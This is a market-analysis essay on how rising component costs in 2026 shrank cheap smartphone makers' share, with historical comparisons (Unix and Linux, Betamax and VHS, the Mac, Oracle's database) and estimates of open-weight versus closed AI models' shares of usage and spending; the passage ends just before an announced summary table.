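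A premium maker can use its wider margin to raise prices less than cheaper rivals do. Suppose a buyer thinks a $600 phone is worth $150 more than a $400 one, and so buys the cheaper phone. If the cheaper phone goes up by $80 and the $600 phone by $20, the gap falls from $200 to $140, and the buyer now chooses the more expensive phone despite its higher price. Spread over two years of interest-free payments, the $140 gap is less than $6 a month. Nabila Popal of IDC observed that buyers increasingly chose premium brands in the second quarter, as the price gap shrank and credit was easy to get.

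The price gap between premium and cheap phones can also widen. If both makers in the table passed on their whole cost increase, the premium phone's price would rise by $101 more than the cheap one's. Cheap phones would still lose customers, because some people could no longer afford any new phone.

The earlier worked example shows both effects. Hosts sold the open product at its cost of 0.10, and the closed product cost 0.16 to supply. The next table shows what happens when those costs rise and the closed firm again chooses its most profitable price.

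| Change in cost | Buy the cheap product | Buy the premium product | Buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 40% | 14% |
| Both rise by 0.10 | 31% | 40% | 29% |
| Cheap product rises by 0.10, premium by 0.07 | 26% | 45% | 29% |

When the costs of both products rise equally, the premium firm keeps all its customers, while almost a third of the cheap product's customers stop buying altogether. If the premium product's cost rises less, the premium firm also wins customers from the cheap product.

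### Which makers shipped fewer phones

IDC counts the phones that makers ship to shops and distributors, where they may wait months for a buyer. The third-quarter figures, from *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (Gibson, 2026), are preliminary. IDC first estimated the second-quarter fall at 6.7% and later revised it to 7.4%.

| Maker | Shipments, Q2 2026 | Change from Q2 2025 | Shipments, Q3 2026 | Change from Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
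|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 62.7 million | +8.1% | 57.8 million | –5.8% | 18.7% | 22.6% |
| Apple | 55.7 million | +14.9% | 57.3 million | –4.0% | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| Xiaomi | 31.2 million | –26.4% | 30.7 million | –29.2% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| OPPO | 28.9 million | –17.1% | 25.6 million | –34.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| vivo | 21.2 million | –19.6% | 19.1 million | –31.5% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Others | 76.6 million | –13.1% | 64.8 million | –32.5% | 29.3% | 25.4% |
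| All makers | 276.3 million | –7.4% | 255.3 million | –22.0% | 100% | 100% |

The third-quarter fall was the largest IDC had ever recorded. Makers shipped 72 million fewer phones than a year earlier, and Samsung and Apple together accounted for only 6 million of the difference.

Samsung and Xiaomi both use Android, so the operating system cannot explain why one gained share and the other lost it. A Counterpoint Research forecast, summarized in 凤凰网's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026), attributes Samsung's resilience to its production of many of its own components (including memory), its full range of phones, and its long-standing ties with mobile networks and shops. IDC says that Samsung and Apple also secured their supplies early. Making its own memory does not fully protect Samsung from the price rise, because it could have sold those chips to data centres at the new, higher price.

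Xiaomi depended more on cheap phones, and IDC says the company deliberately cut back on them to protect its profits. Xiaomi therefore chose to give up some of the market share it lost, though rising costs forced that choice.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the phones, fell even at companies that gained market share. Counterpoint analyst Shiwen Ma (2026) reports in *Global Smartphone Gross Profit Tracker by Brand, Q2 2026* that every major maker except Apple had a lower gross margin than a year earlier. The industry's overall margin fell only from 26.7% to 26%, and its total gross profit rose 7.3%, because Apple, which already earned most of the industry's profit, had another very strong quarter. The industry totals therefore understate the trouble at companies that sell cheap phones.

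Shipments of the cheapest phones fell the most. Makers shipped 173 million phones priced under $100 in 2025, and in the second quarter of 2026 shipments in that group were almost 60% lower than a year earlier. The drop overstates how many models disappeared, because a phone whose price rises from $95 to $110 leaves the group but stays on sale, although a buyer with only $100 can no longer afford it.

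### Shipments and sales tell different stories

Counterpoint, another research firm, estimated that third-quarter smartphone shipments fell 20% (Singh, 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*). Omdia's preliminary estimate was also 20%, after a 6% fall in the second quarter (Semiconductor Today, *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition*).

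Sales to customers fell more steadily than shipments, by 11% in the second quarter and 16% in the third, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. They fell faster than shipments in the spring and more slowly in the summer, as we would expect if shops built up stock and then sold it. Differences between the firms' methods may explain some of this pattern, but Counterpoint did find low stocks in some regions by November.

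IDC has Apple's third-quarter shipments falling by 4%, while Counterpoint has iPhone sales rising by 2%. Both figures can be right because shipments and sales are different measures.

### Where Android's lost buyers went

Counterpoint's sales figures also show each system's share.

| Market | System | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Android | 79% | 74% |
| World | iPhone (iOS) | 17% | 21% |
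| World | HarmonyOS | 4% | 5% |
| United States | Android | 45% | 46% |
| India | Android | 92% | 92% |
| China | Android | 69% | 60% |

In the third quarter of 2026, Android had its lowest share for any third quarter, and the iPhone had its highest. The iPhone gained four points of share mainly because the market shrank, not because Android users switched in large numbers. For every 100 smartphones that people bought in the third quarter of 2025, they bought only 84 a year later. Android phones fell from 79 of that total to about 62, while iPhones stayed at about 17.

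Some Android users bought iPhones, and their purchases may have made up for those that iPhone owners put off. But on balance, most of the sales Android lost did not go to Apple. Counterpoint expects the same in 2027, with some buyers moving to a better phone but more keeping their old one or buying a refurbished one.

The figures for individual countries support this. Android held its share in India and gained a point in the United States. Its worldwide share can still fall if sales drop fastest in the countries where nearly everyone uses Android. IDC predicted in August that shipments to emerging markets would fall by more than 20% over the year. But in China, Android lost share to both the iPhone and Huawei. Huawei bought more of its components from Chinese suppliers, and it didn't raise its prices until September, after Android makers had raised theirs. Its sales in China rose 12% in the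 third quarter.

Even after this fall, people bought about three and a half Android phones for every iPhone. Android's share of phones in use will have changed less than its share of sales, because people who put off buying a new phone are still using their old one. Developers need users and Google earns money from their searches, whether their phones are new or old. A shortage can therefore badly hurt the makers of cheap Android phones while doing much less harm to Android itself.

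### Will the cheapest phones come back?

In August, IDC changed its forecast for 2026 smartphone shipments from a 13.9% fall to a 16.7% fall, with Android down 24.3% and the iPhone down 1.3% (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). In December, it forecast a smaller fall of 14% for the whole market and 21.4% for Android. The 2026 figures below follow from the new 2027 forecasts, which 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) gives in units and as changes from 2026.

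| System | 2026 shipments | Share | 2027 shipments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 784 million | 72% | 660 million | 69% |
| iPhone (iOS) | 254 million | 23% | 247 million | 26% |
| HarmonyOS | 52 million | 5% | 46 million | 5% |

Some of the fall in Android shipments in 2026 is probably due to Huawei changing its software. In August IDC expected HarmonyOS shipments to nearly triple, but Counterpoint expects Huawei's total shipments to grow by only 12%. Most of the extra HarmonyOS phones must therefore replace Huawei models that ran older software containing Android code, and IDC seems to have counted those models as Android phones. The change could explain about 30 million of the roughly 213 million drop in Android shipments in the December forecast.

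IDC's forecast is much worse for phones under $200 than for Android as a whole. Makers shipped 533 million of these phones in 2025. IDC now expects shipments of about 180 million in 2027, down from its previous forecast of 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Shipments of all other phones would rise from about 734 million to 773 million over the same period, partly because some models that used to sell for less than $200 will cost more than that. The market's whole decline between 2025 and 2027 would therefore come from phones under $200.

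These forecasts are uncertain. In February 2026, IDC expected the market to grow 2% in 2027, but by December it expected a fall of 12.6%. Counterpoint forecasts a fall of only 6%. Both firms expect growth to return in 2028, but that is uncertain too.

The cheapest phones might not come back when growth returns. Popal and Jeronimo (2026) called phones under $100 "permanently uneconomical" because they did not expect memory to return to its old price. However, GeekRadar reports that the research firm TrendForce thinks older kinds of memory could start getting cheaper sooner than expected in 2027, partly because phone makers are ordering less.

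Cheaper memory would help only if phone makers are still in the market. Lucas Zhong, an analyst at Omdia, warns that a brand that leaves a market may need years to win back the attention of shops and customers. A company that expects to want those customers in 2028 therefore has a reason to keep selling cheap phones at a loss, if it can cover the loss with profits from something else. Samsung can, but many small Android brands sell little besides cheap phones.

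## What happened in servers, personal computers, video recorders and databases?

Smartphones are a single case, and both surviving systems have very rich owners, so this section looks at five older contests in computing and home video where conditions differed. Proprietary Unix systems lost most of their market, and Betamax lost its entire market. The Mac and Oracle's database have survived alongside cheaper rivals. Linux is free but still has only a small share of desktop computers.

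### Linux and proprietary Unix on servers

Linux is an operating system that is free to copy and change, and it runs on x86 processors, the chips Intel and AMD make for ordinary computers. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, began writing it in 1991. By the late 1990s companies were using it on servers, the machines that store data and run websites and business systems for many users.

Linux imitated Unix, an operating system that dates from around 1970. Sun Microsystems, IBM and Hewlett-Packard (HP) each sold their own version of Unix on servers built around their own processors. Sun's version, Solaris, ran mainly on its SPARC chips. Like Apple with the iPhone, each company controlled both the hardware and the software, and charged a lot for them.

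In 2000, buyers spent about $60 billion on servers, including $29 billion on Unix machines, $13.9 billion on Windows machines and only $1.7 billion on Linux machines, according to IDC figures in Bekker (2001), *IDC: Server Sales Grew in Q4*. But Linux made up 25.7% of the copies of server operating systems that vendors shipped in 2001, more than twice the 11.6% for all versions of Unix together (Bekker, 2002, *IDC: Windows Servers Grow Market Share in Tough 2001*). Linux software still brought in only $80 million that year (Bekker, 2002, *IDC: Linux Revenues Declined in 2001*). That is at most $55 for each of roughly 1.5 million server copies.

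Revenue took another decade to shift from Unix to Linux. Unix server revenue averaged over $7 billion a quarter in 2000. It fell to $4.3 billion in the second quarter of 2006, according to ServerWatch's *The State of Enterprise Unix*, and to $1.3 billion in the third quarter of 2013, when buyers spent $3.4 billion on Linux servers (Kerner, 2013, *Linux Server Revenues Rise as UNIX Falls in 3Q13*). Linux's growth was uneven, and in 2006 it lost market share to Windows on x86 servers because fewer companies were moving to it from Unix, according to eWeek's *Linux Losing Market Share to Windows Server*.

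Sun Microsystems depended on Unix more than IBM or HP did. The table uses figures from Sun's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators, for the year to June 2003.

| Year to June | Revenue | Gross margin | Research and development | Research and development as a share of revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $15.7 billion | 52% | $1.6 billion | 10% | $1.9 billion |
| 2001 | $18.3 billion | 45% | $2.0 billion | 11% | $0.9 billion |
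| 2002 | $12.5 billion | 39% | $1.8 billion | 15% | –$0.6 billion |
| 2003 | $11.4 billion | 43% | $1.8 billion | 16% | –$3.4 billion |

Most of the 2003 loss came from writing down past acquisitions and tax assets. The more lasting problem was the spending in the research column. Sun had to keep designing its own processors and operating system, so this cost (*F* in the earlier worked example) barely fell when revenue dropped by more than a third, while the profit available to pay for it disappeared.

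Sun's sales began to slump when the internet start-ups that had bought many of its servers ran out of money in 2001, but that does not explain why sales failed to recover. Brian Wilson, a Sun executive, said later that the company had tied Solaris to SPARC "at a time when SPARC was no longer the fastest chip", according to Datamation. In *Is Sun Rowing Upstream Without a Paddle?* (Rubens, 2010), one customer said his company had replaced two Solaris machines with two Dell servers running Linux. The new servers were 30% faster, and maintenance fell from about $70,000 a year to under $1,700. This is only one customer's account, but in it the premium product had become both slower and more expensive than the cheap one. Sun was losing customers to cheap systems from Dell while IBM and HP competed for the most demanding ones, as Knowledge at Wharton described at the time.

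Linux also benefited from its similarity to Unix. Programmers could move many Unix programs to it with modest changes, and makers of commercial software, including databases, released Linux versions of their products (IDC's *Choosing Linux as a Strategic Platform*). Large business systems took much longer to move. In 2012, many applications still ran on proprietary Unix, and Gartner's *The Future of Unix* forecast that 65% of them would move to x86 servers by 2017.

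Sun's rivals reacted sooner. IBM and HP began selling x86 servers with Linux and expanded their consulting services, while Sun mostly defended its existing business, according to TahawulTech. Sun lost $1.9 billion in the second half of 2008, and in April 2009 Oracle agreed to buy it for about $7.4 billion (Oracle, 2009).

### Who paid for Linux, and who profited

IBM sold its own version of Unix, AIX, but became the best-known backer of Linux, the free alternative. In December 2000 its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, said IBM would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year (Wilcox, 2000, *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001*). In January 2001 IBM (2001) announced a further plan to invest more than $300 million in Linux services over three years.

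IBM could make money from Linux without charging for it, because customers who adopted it still needed servers, installation and support. Sharing the work also saved money. IBM's president, Sam Palmisano, told a Linux conference that even a company spending $5 billion a year on research could not match thousands of outside programmers (InternetNews' *IBM Wholeheartedly Embracing Linux*). IBM probably also liked the idea of weakening Sun and Microsoft. Its motives had not changed much by 2013, when it promised a second $1 billion, mainly to make Linux run well on its own Power servers (Linux Pro Magazine's *IBM Invests $1 Billion in Linux*).

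Red Hat, the most successful company to specialize in Linux, sold subscriptions for tested versions and support. Its revenue reached about $3.4 billion in its last full year before IBM bought it in 2019 for $34 billion. Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing on servers that mostly run Linux, had revenue of $107.6 billion and an operating profit of $39.8 billion in 2024. Much of that profit comes from Amazon's data centres and its own software, so Linux accounts for only part of it. But Linux let Amazon build the business without paying for an operating system, and O'Reilly argues that open-source software allowed Amazon and Google to grow outside Microsoft's control.

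The cloud companies now also shape the hardware business where Sun used to compete. In the second quarter of 2026, manufacturers that sell directly to large buyers, usually building to the buyer's design, took 54% of the world's $166.3 billion in server revenue (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*).

Closed software survived on servers alongside free software. Windows servers took 45.8% of revenue in the last quarter of 2011, compared with 18.4% for Linux servers, according to Linux Today's *Linux servers keep growing, Windows & Unix keep shrinking*. These figures leave out machines on which the owner installed Linux later, but Windows still held up much better than Unix. Windows ran on the same cheap x86 machines as Linux, so Microsoft only had to persuade buyers that its software was worth the licence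 fee, while Sun also had to persuade them to buy an expensive machine.

A little of the old Unix business survives. IBM still develops AIX, its version of Unix, for banks, insurers and other customers who want a system that behaves the same way for decades, and in 2025 it adapted AIX to its newest processors (Voss). HP's successor company ended standard support for its own version, HP-UX, on 31 December 2025 (SAP's *FAQ*).

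### VHS and Betamax

Sony owned Betamax, launched in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) owned VHS, launched in 1976. Other manufacturers needed a licence for either, so neither videotape format was open in the way that Linux is. Betamax was not clearly the premium product either. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) found that basic models of both kinds sold at similar prices and that neither format kept a lead in features or picture quality for long. The difference was that JVC recruited more partners and offered them better terms.

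| Year | Betamax recorders produced | VHS recorders produced | Betamax's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 61% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% |
| 1981 | 3.0 million | 6.5 million | 32% |
| 1984 | 6.0 million | 23.5 million | 20% |
| 1985 | 3.4 million | 41.0 million | 8% |
| 1988 | 148,000 | 44.8 million | 0.3% |

Production of Betamax machines grew tenfold from 1978 to 1984, but Betamax's share halved. Production peaked just before the format collapsed. Sony kept making a few Betamax recorders for the Japanese market until 2002, long after the format had failed the test for coexistence.

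Sony lost its early lead largely because of how it dealt with other companies. When it asked Matsushita (now Panasonic) and JVC to adopt Betamax in 1974, it had already begun preparing its factory, so it could no longer change the design cheaply. Matsushita and the American television maker RCA thought a one-hour tape was too short. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony said Betamax was not ready. Sony also refused to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names.

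Unlike Sony, JVC showed partners an unfinished video recorder design, let them help improve it, and supplied complete recorders to companies that could not yet make their own. By the end of 1976 it had won over Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, as well as its parent company, Matsushita. These brands already sold nearly 60% of Japan's colour televisions, compared with 37% for Sony and its allies, and they could sell video recorders through the same shops.

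Matsushita supplied the manufacturing capacity. In early 1977 RCA asked for a machine that could record a whole football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers to the problem. Within two months they had doubled the recording time to four hours, and Matsushita won the contract. Within a year or so the VHS group had two-thirds of Japan's capacity to make video recorders. The American company Zenith, which bought its Betamax machines from Sony, was paying $100 more for each than RCA paid for a VHS machine.

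Betamax was already losing to VHS before film rentals took off. Its share had fallen to 34% in 1980, and in the late 1970s three-quarters of American video recorder owners bought no recorded tapes. Accounts of the contest often stress the indirect network effect of rentals, since shops stocked more tapes in the more popular format. Cusumano and colleagues conclude that VHS would probably have won in the long run without rentals, but that rentals removed Betamax's last chance of surviving as a second format.

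Betamax might have survived by serving people who cared most about recording broadcasts in high quality or making home movies, and who did not need a rental shop. Sony would have had to offer them something VHS could not, but its rivals usually copied its new features within months. For example, Sony introduced high-fidelity sound in April 1983, and Matsushita had it in May.

People who already owned Betamax tapes had a reason to buy another Betamax recorder, but there were too few of them to matter. The Betamax and VHS groups had made about 1.1 million machines in total by the end of 1977, and they made 29.5 million in 1984 alone. When a market grows this fast, most buyers are new and have no earlier format to switch from.

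According to an NYU Stern teaching case, JVC earned little on its investment because it shared VHS so freely.

### The Mac and the Windows PC

Microsoft licensed its operating systems, first MS-DOS and later Windows, to any paying manufacturer. Dozens of companies made compatible personal computers from standard parts and competed hard on price. The software remained proprietary, so the cheap side of this market was open in the same limited sense as VHS.

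Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984 and did not license the computer or its operating system to other manufacturers. For several years the Mac was much easier to use than other personal computers, and it became the standard machine in publishing and graphic design. Windows 95 removed most of that advantage for ordinary office users. Apple's revenue fell from $11.1 billion in its 1995 financial year to $7.1 billion in 1997, and it lost nearly $1.9 billion across 1996 and 1997. Its share of worldwide personal computer sales, about 8% in 1995, fell by more than half. Steve Jobs, who returned to run the company in 1997, later said it had been 90 days from bankruptcy.

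By then Apple had already tried licensing the Mac operating system to other manufacturers, as its rival did with its own. It started in 1995, hoping they would reach new customers. Instead, several of them sold faster or cheaper machines to people who had been buying Apple's most profitable models, and Apple earned far less in licence fees than it lost in profit. Jobs ended the programme in 1997.

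He also made a deal with Microsoft, which agreed in August 1997 to keep producing Office for the Mac for five years and bought $150 million of Apple shares. Office probably mattered more than the money. A computer that could not open Word and Excel documents was hard to use in most workplaces, and customers who expected Office to disappear would have had good reason to leave at once. Microsoft had reasons to help, since it made money from Office on the Mac, wanted to settle a patent dispute, and was under investigation by US competition authorities.

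Apple cut most of its models, and the iMac of 1998 helped it return to profit. But Windows still had 93% of desktop operating system shipments in 2001, according to Bekker, and the Mac's share of computer sales was about 2% in 2004. The Mac then recovered slowly, helped by the popularity of the iPod and iPhone, by web applications that worked on any computer, and by a switch to Intel processors in 2006 that let owners run Windows as well. In 2020 Apple began moving the Mac to processors of its own design, which gave its laptops unusually long battery life.

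Apple sold about 9% of the world's personal computers in 2024. Its Mac revenue that year was about $30 billion, or roughly $1,300 per machine, and rose to $33.7 billion in its 2025 financial year. The Mac has clearly passed the test for coexistence, over more than 40 years. But it could easily have failed in 1997, and it survived partly because of a decision by Microsoft, its strongest competitor.

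### Linux on desktop computers

Linux, a free operating system, displaced Unix on servers but has never taken much of the desktop market from Windows. In 2000 it had less than 2% of the desktop market (Webster, 2001, *InfoWorld*). In 2024 it accounted for about 4% of web use on desktop computers, according to the measurement firm StatCounter. Linux's price and licence are the same in both markets, so something else must explain the difference.

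The most obvious explanation for Linux's greater success on servers than on personal computers is the software available for it. A company that sets up a web server needs only a few programs. Most of them already run on Linux, and the company's own programmers can write the rest. An office worker needs Word, Excel and perhaps a dozen specialized programs that nobody has written for Linux. Microsoft sold both Windows and Office, so it had little reason to offer Office on a free rival to Windows.

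Switching from Windows to Linux proved hard for the city of Munich, which moved about 15,000 municipal computers to Linux in the decade to 2013 but voted in 2017 to go back. Staff had complained about incompatible documents and missing programs, though supporters of the project blamed the way the city ran its IT departments.

Games provide a small test of the same explanation. In 2018 the games company Valve released software that lets many Windows games run on Linux, and in 2022 it released a handheld Linux console. Linux's share of users in Valve's monthly survey rose from under 1% before these changes to 3% in late 2025. Easing the software shortage clearly helped, but most players stayed with Windows.

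Most people also get Windows with a new computer and never see a separate bill, so a free system saves them nothing unless the manufacturer lowers its price. A business paying licence fees for 10,000 servers, by contrast, would notice the cost.

Microsoft cut the price of Windows on small, cheap laptops, where Linux threatened it. In 2007 the Taiwanese company Asus began selling a very cheap small laptop with Linux, and other companies followed. Microsoft kept its older Windows XP available longer for these machines and, according to press reports in 2009, accepted less than $15 a copy after rebates, compared with $50 to $60 for Windows on an ordinary computer. By early 2009 Windows was on more than 90% of the small laptops sold in the United States. Microsoft acted much like the forward-looking firm in the formal model of Windows and Linux, which gives up profit now to protect its base of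 users.

No company had as much to gain from desktop Linux as IBM did from Linux on servers. Red Hat earned its money from servers, and Canonical, which makes the popular desktop version Ubuntu, relied for years on its founder's fortune. Google, however, had a strong reason to fund desktop Linux, because it earns money when people use the web. Its Linux-based Chromebooks run mainly web applications, so they depend less on desktop programs written for Linux, and they became very common in American schools.

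Most Windows users don't leave even when staying costs them money. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, although many older computers could not run Windows 11. Linux would have kept those computers useful for free. In *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases*, Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) instead describe a wave of upgrades, with computer shipments up 9.6% in the last quarter of 2025. Worries about tariffs and supplies also brought some purchases forward.

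### Oracle and the open-source databases

A database stores records such as orders and bank balances, and lets many programs read and change them at once without corrupting the data. MySQL, which a Swedish company released in 1995, and PostgreSQL, which grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, are free and open-source. Oracle has sold a proprietary database since 1979, and large companies pay Oracle a great deal for licences and yearly support.

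MySQL spread with the web. Together with Linux, the Apache web server and a programming language such as PHP, it gave start-ups a free set of tools for building a site. PostgreSQL later became more popular. In a 2024 survey of programmers by the website Stack Overflow, 49% said they had used PostgreSQL in the past year, 40% MySQL and 10% Oracle.

Oracle still makes a lot of money. It does not publish its database revenue separately, but in its 2025 financial year it earned about $19.5 billion from support contracts for software that customers already own, much of it databases. Gartner estimated that Oracle's share of all database spending fell from a little over a third in 2017 to about a fifth in 2021. But the market roughly doubled in those four years, so Oracle's database revenue probably held steady or rose. Most of the growth went to other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon.

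Switching costs explain much of this. A company may have spent 20 years writing programs that depend on features only Oracle offers, and an error in moving them could stop it from taking orders or paying staff. Amazon sells databases that compete with Oracle's, so it had strong reasons to leave, but moving nearly 7,500 Oracle databases still took years and involved more than 100 teams. It finished in 2019 and said the move cut its database costs by over 60%. Few companies could have done the same, and for many, Oracle's price is lower than the cost and risk of leaving.

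Oracle also remained better for some of the most demanding work, such as running one very large database across several machines without interruption, but start-ups rarely needed that. A company can also use Oracle for its accounts and PostgreSQL for its new website, so one product can gain business without the other immediately losing it. But Oracle's position is weaker among new applications than among old ones, so its current revenue will overstate its future position if companies gradually retire the old ones.

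Oracle even owns MySQL, a free rival to its own database. Sun bought MySQL for $1 billion in 2008, according to TMS Outsource's *What Happened to Sun Microsystems*, and Oracle acquired Sun in 2010. Michael Widenius, one of MySQL's founders, feared that Oracle would neglect it and started a separate version, MariaDB, from the same source code. No one owns PostgreSQL, another free rival. The companies that pay its programmers include cloud providers that sell hosted versions of it.

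These hosts have caused trouble for database companies that depend on a single open-source product. In 2018 MongoDB changed its licence to require any cloud company offering its database as a service to publish all the software it used to do so. Redis made a similar change in 2024. Like the sponsors of Linux, both companies had found that a cloud provider could earn more from their software than they did.

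### Which conditions separate the outcomes

The table shows whether the product most at risk in each case met five conditions that might have helped it survive. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Product at risk | Buyers with different needs | Software or content available for both sides | Cost of leaving | Money for new versions | Lasting advantage in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
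| Proprietary Unix | Yes | Increasingly | Moderate; high for large systems | Yes, until sales fell | Only for a few uses | A small niche |
| Betamax | Few | Yes, until rental shops chose VHS | Low, as most buyers were new | Yes | No | Displaced |
| Mac | Yes | Yes, for the main office and design programs | High | Nearly ran out in 1997 | Yes, for some buyers | A small premium line |
| Linux on desktops | Yes, such as programmers | Few leading programs | Low | Little | No, for most buyers | A very small share |
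| Oracle's database | Yes | Yes; many companies use several databases | Very high | Yes | Yes, for demanding work | Lasting revenue, smaller share |

A rich sponsor was not enough to make a product last. Sony was larger and better known than JVC, and Sun was spending $2 billion a year on research when its sales began to fall. Apple, by contrast, nearly ran out of money in 1997 and recovered. No product lasts without money, but companies often run out of it because they have lost customers.

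When developers multihome, or write for more than one platform, buyers can choose between platforms on quality and price. This protects a platform if some buyers prefer it and otherwise speeds its decline. The Mac needed Microsoft Office, and desktop Linux has suffered from not having it. On servers, the same commercial programs became available for Linux and Unix, which helped customers leave Unix.

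Switching costs mostly delay the loss of customers. They have protected Oracle for decades and slowed the decline of Unix, but they did little to help either win new customers. The delay is shorter in a fast-growing market, because more of the buyers are new and have nothing to switch from. Betamax had about a million recorders in homes when its market was about to grow to tens of millions a year, so switching costs gave it little protection.

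A lasting advantage in quality best separates the premium products that survived from those that did not. The Mac and Oracle's database kept one, at least for some buyers, while Betamax and most Unix systems lost theirs. The advantage also has to be worth more than any extra cost. Solaris remained a good operating system, but it ran best only on machines that cost much more than the alternative. This agrees with the earlier worked example, in which no price is profitable once the gap in quality is worth less than the difference in running costs.

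Whether a product was open or closed does not predict how it fared. Linux won on servers but made little progress on desktops, and open-source databases grew large without ruining Oracle. Windows, which is closed, held its place on servers even though Linux displaced Solaris there.

### Why these cases prove less than they seem to

Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations, and there are only five cases, so almost any set of results would have fitted some explanation. The entries for quality are also easier to fill in once we know who won. Cusumano and colleagues compared video recorders' features and dates model by model, which is good evidence, but nobody has measured the Mac's advantage in the same way.

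The cases are not independent. Linux appears in two of them and helped create the web companies that made MySQL popular. Microsoft's decisions affected the Mac, desktop Linux and the server market, so a different Microsoft policy in the 1990s might have changed three of the five results.

These cases are also famous, and people tend to retell contests in which one side clearly won or narrowly survived. NetWare, Novell's proprietary system for office networks, is much less known. It had 11.7% of server operating system shipments in 2001, slightly more than all versions of Unix combined. It ran on cheap x86 machines and had loyal customers, but it lost them mainly to Windows, and Novell ended general support for it in 2010. Including more cases like NetWare might make closed products look weaker, or at least make cheap hardware look like a poorer defence.

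"Open" also means different things in these cases. Other programmers can continue developing Linux, MySQL and PostgreSQL from the source code even if a sponsor leaves, as MariaDB's developers did with MySQL. VHS and Windows were proprietary, but many manufacturers could license them, and their owners could set the terms. An open-weight model does not fit either kind exactly, because outsiders can run and adapt it freely but cannot easily build its successor.

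Finally, the result depends on when we look. In 1984 Betamax recorders were selling better than ever. In the summer of 1997 most observers would have called the Mac a failure, and in 2000 Unix servers still accounted for nearly half of all server revenue.

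## How is AI use now divided between open-weight and closed models?

Open-weight AI models have a much larger share of use than of spending. Their estimated share of all tokens from September to November 2026 ranged from about a fifth to more than two-thirds, depending on whose use each estimate covered. Their share of spending was 4% in one recent estimate and 14% in another. Linux was in a similar position in 2001, when it made up a quarter of the server operating systems that vendors shipped but brought in very little money.

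Nathan Lambert, who collects data on open-weight models, calls all measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). Most of these measurements come from companies that sell access to AI models or invest in the companies that make them. But much of the disagreement between the measurements has simple causes.

### What US companies use and pay for

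The broadest estimate that covers both usage and spending comes from *2026* (2026), a report by the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo combined its own estimates with a survey by the polling company Morning Consult. The survey covered nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies and ran from 8 to 26 September 2026, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (2026). 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) reports that these decision-makers oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending.

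It found that open-weight models processed 19% of these companies' tokens, up from 11% a year earlier, and received 4% of their spending on models, down from 6%.

Open-weight models have a smaller share of spending than of usage because they are cheaper. The average prices in the report are $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. Of every 100 million tokens, 19 million go through open-weight models and cost $2.47, while the other 81 million cost $56.70. Open-weight models therefore account for 4.2% of the $59.17 total.

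Open-weight models could gain usage and lose spending share in the same year because their prices fell faster than those of closed models. The average price of open-weight models fell from $0.45 per million tokens in 2025 to $0.13 in 2026. The earlier shares imply that closed models cost about $0.87 in 2025, so their price fell by about a fifth. If open-weight models had still cost $0.45 in 2026, the same 19% of tokens would have accounted for 13% of spending.

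Spending on open-weight models rose even as their share fell, because spending on closed models grew faster. 财联社 reports that usage of open-weight models rose 22.5-fold over the year, which works out to about 6.5 times as much spending at the lower price.

Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic has 55% of companies' spending on model access, up from 40%. OpenAI had 31% and Google 9%. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm and an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 very large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) and put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. Each firm's survey ranked its own investment first, though this may not be bias, because the surveys covered different companies and dates. The rankings provide little information about the open-weight share, and Menlo's estimate of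 that share is harder to check.

Menlo's estimate of the open-weight share of usage had fallen from 19% to 11% by 2025, according to a summary on stateofai.pages.dev. The rise in 2026 only returned it to its level of two years before.

### What the gateways recorded

The other main figures come from gateways, services that pass an application's requests to whichever model its developer has chosen. A gateway's owner can count tokens directly rather than rely on what managers remember.

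Databricks, which stores and analyses data for large companies, bases its index on more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). The open-weight share of these organisations' tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, as Blake reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026). This comparison counts only models that Databricks hosts itself, so it excludes requests to models hosted elsewhere, even those that pass through the Databricks gateway.

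Vercel, whose customers mostly build websites and web applications, publishes a monthly index of usage on its own AI gateway. Open-weight models' share of tokens passed half in August, reaching 56%, while their share of spending was 14% (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). By October, their share of tokens was above 70% (heise online, 2026, *Vercel-Index*).

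The marketplace OpenRouter has the longest detailed record. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and found that open-weight models had reached about a third of usage by late 2025. The split did not stay at roughly 30%, where they thought it had settled. In a 2026 snapshot in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that could be assigned to either group.

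The table puts these results together. A dash means that there is no matching figure for spending.

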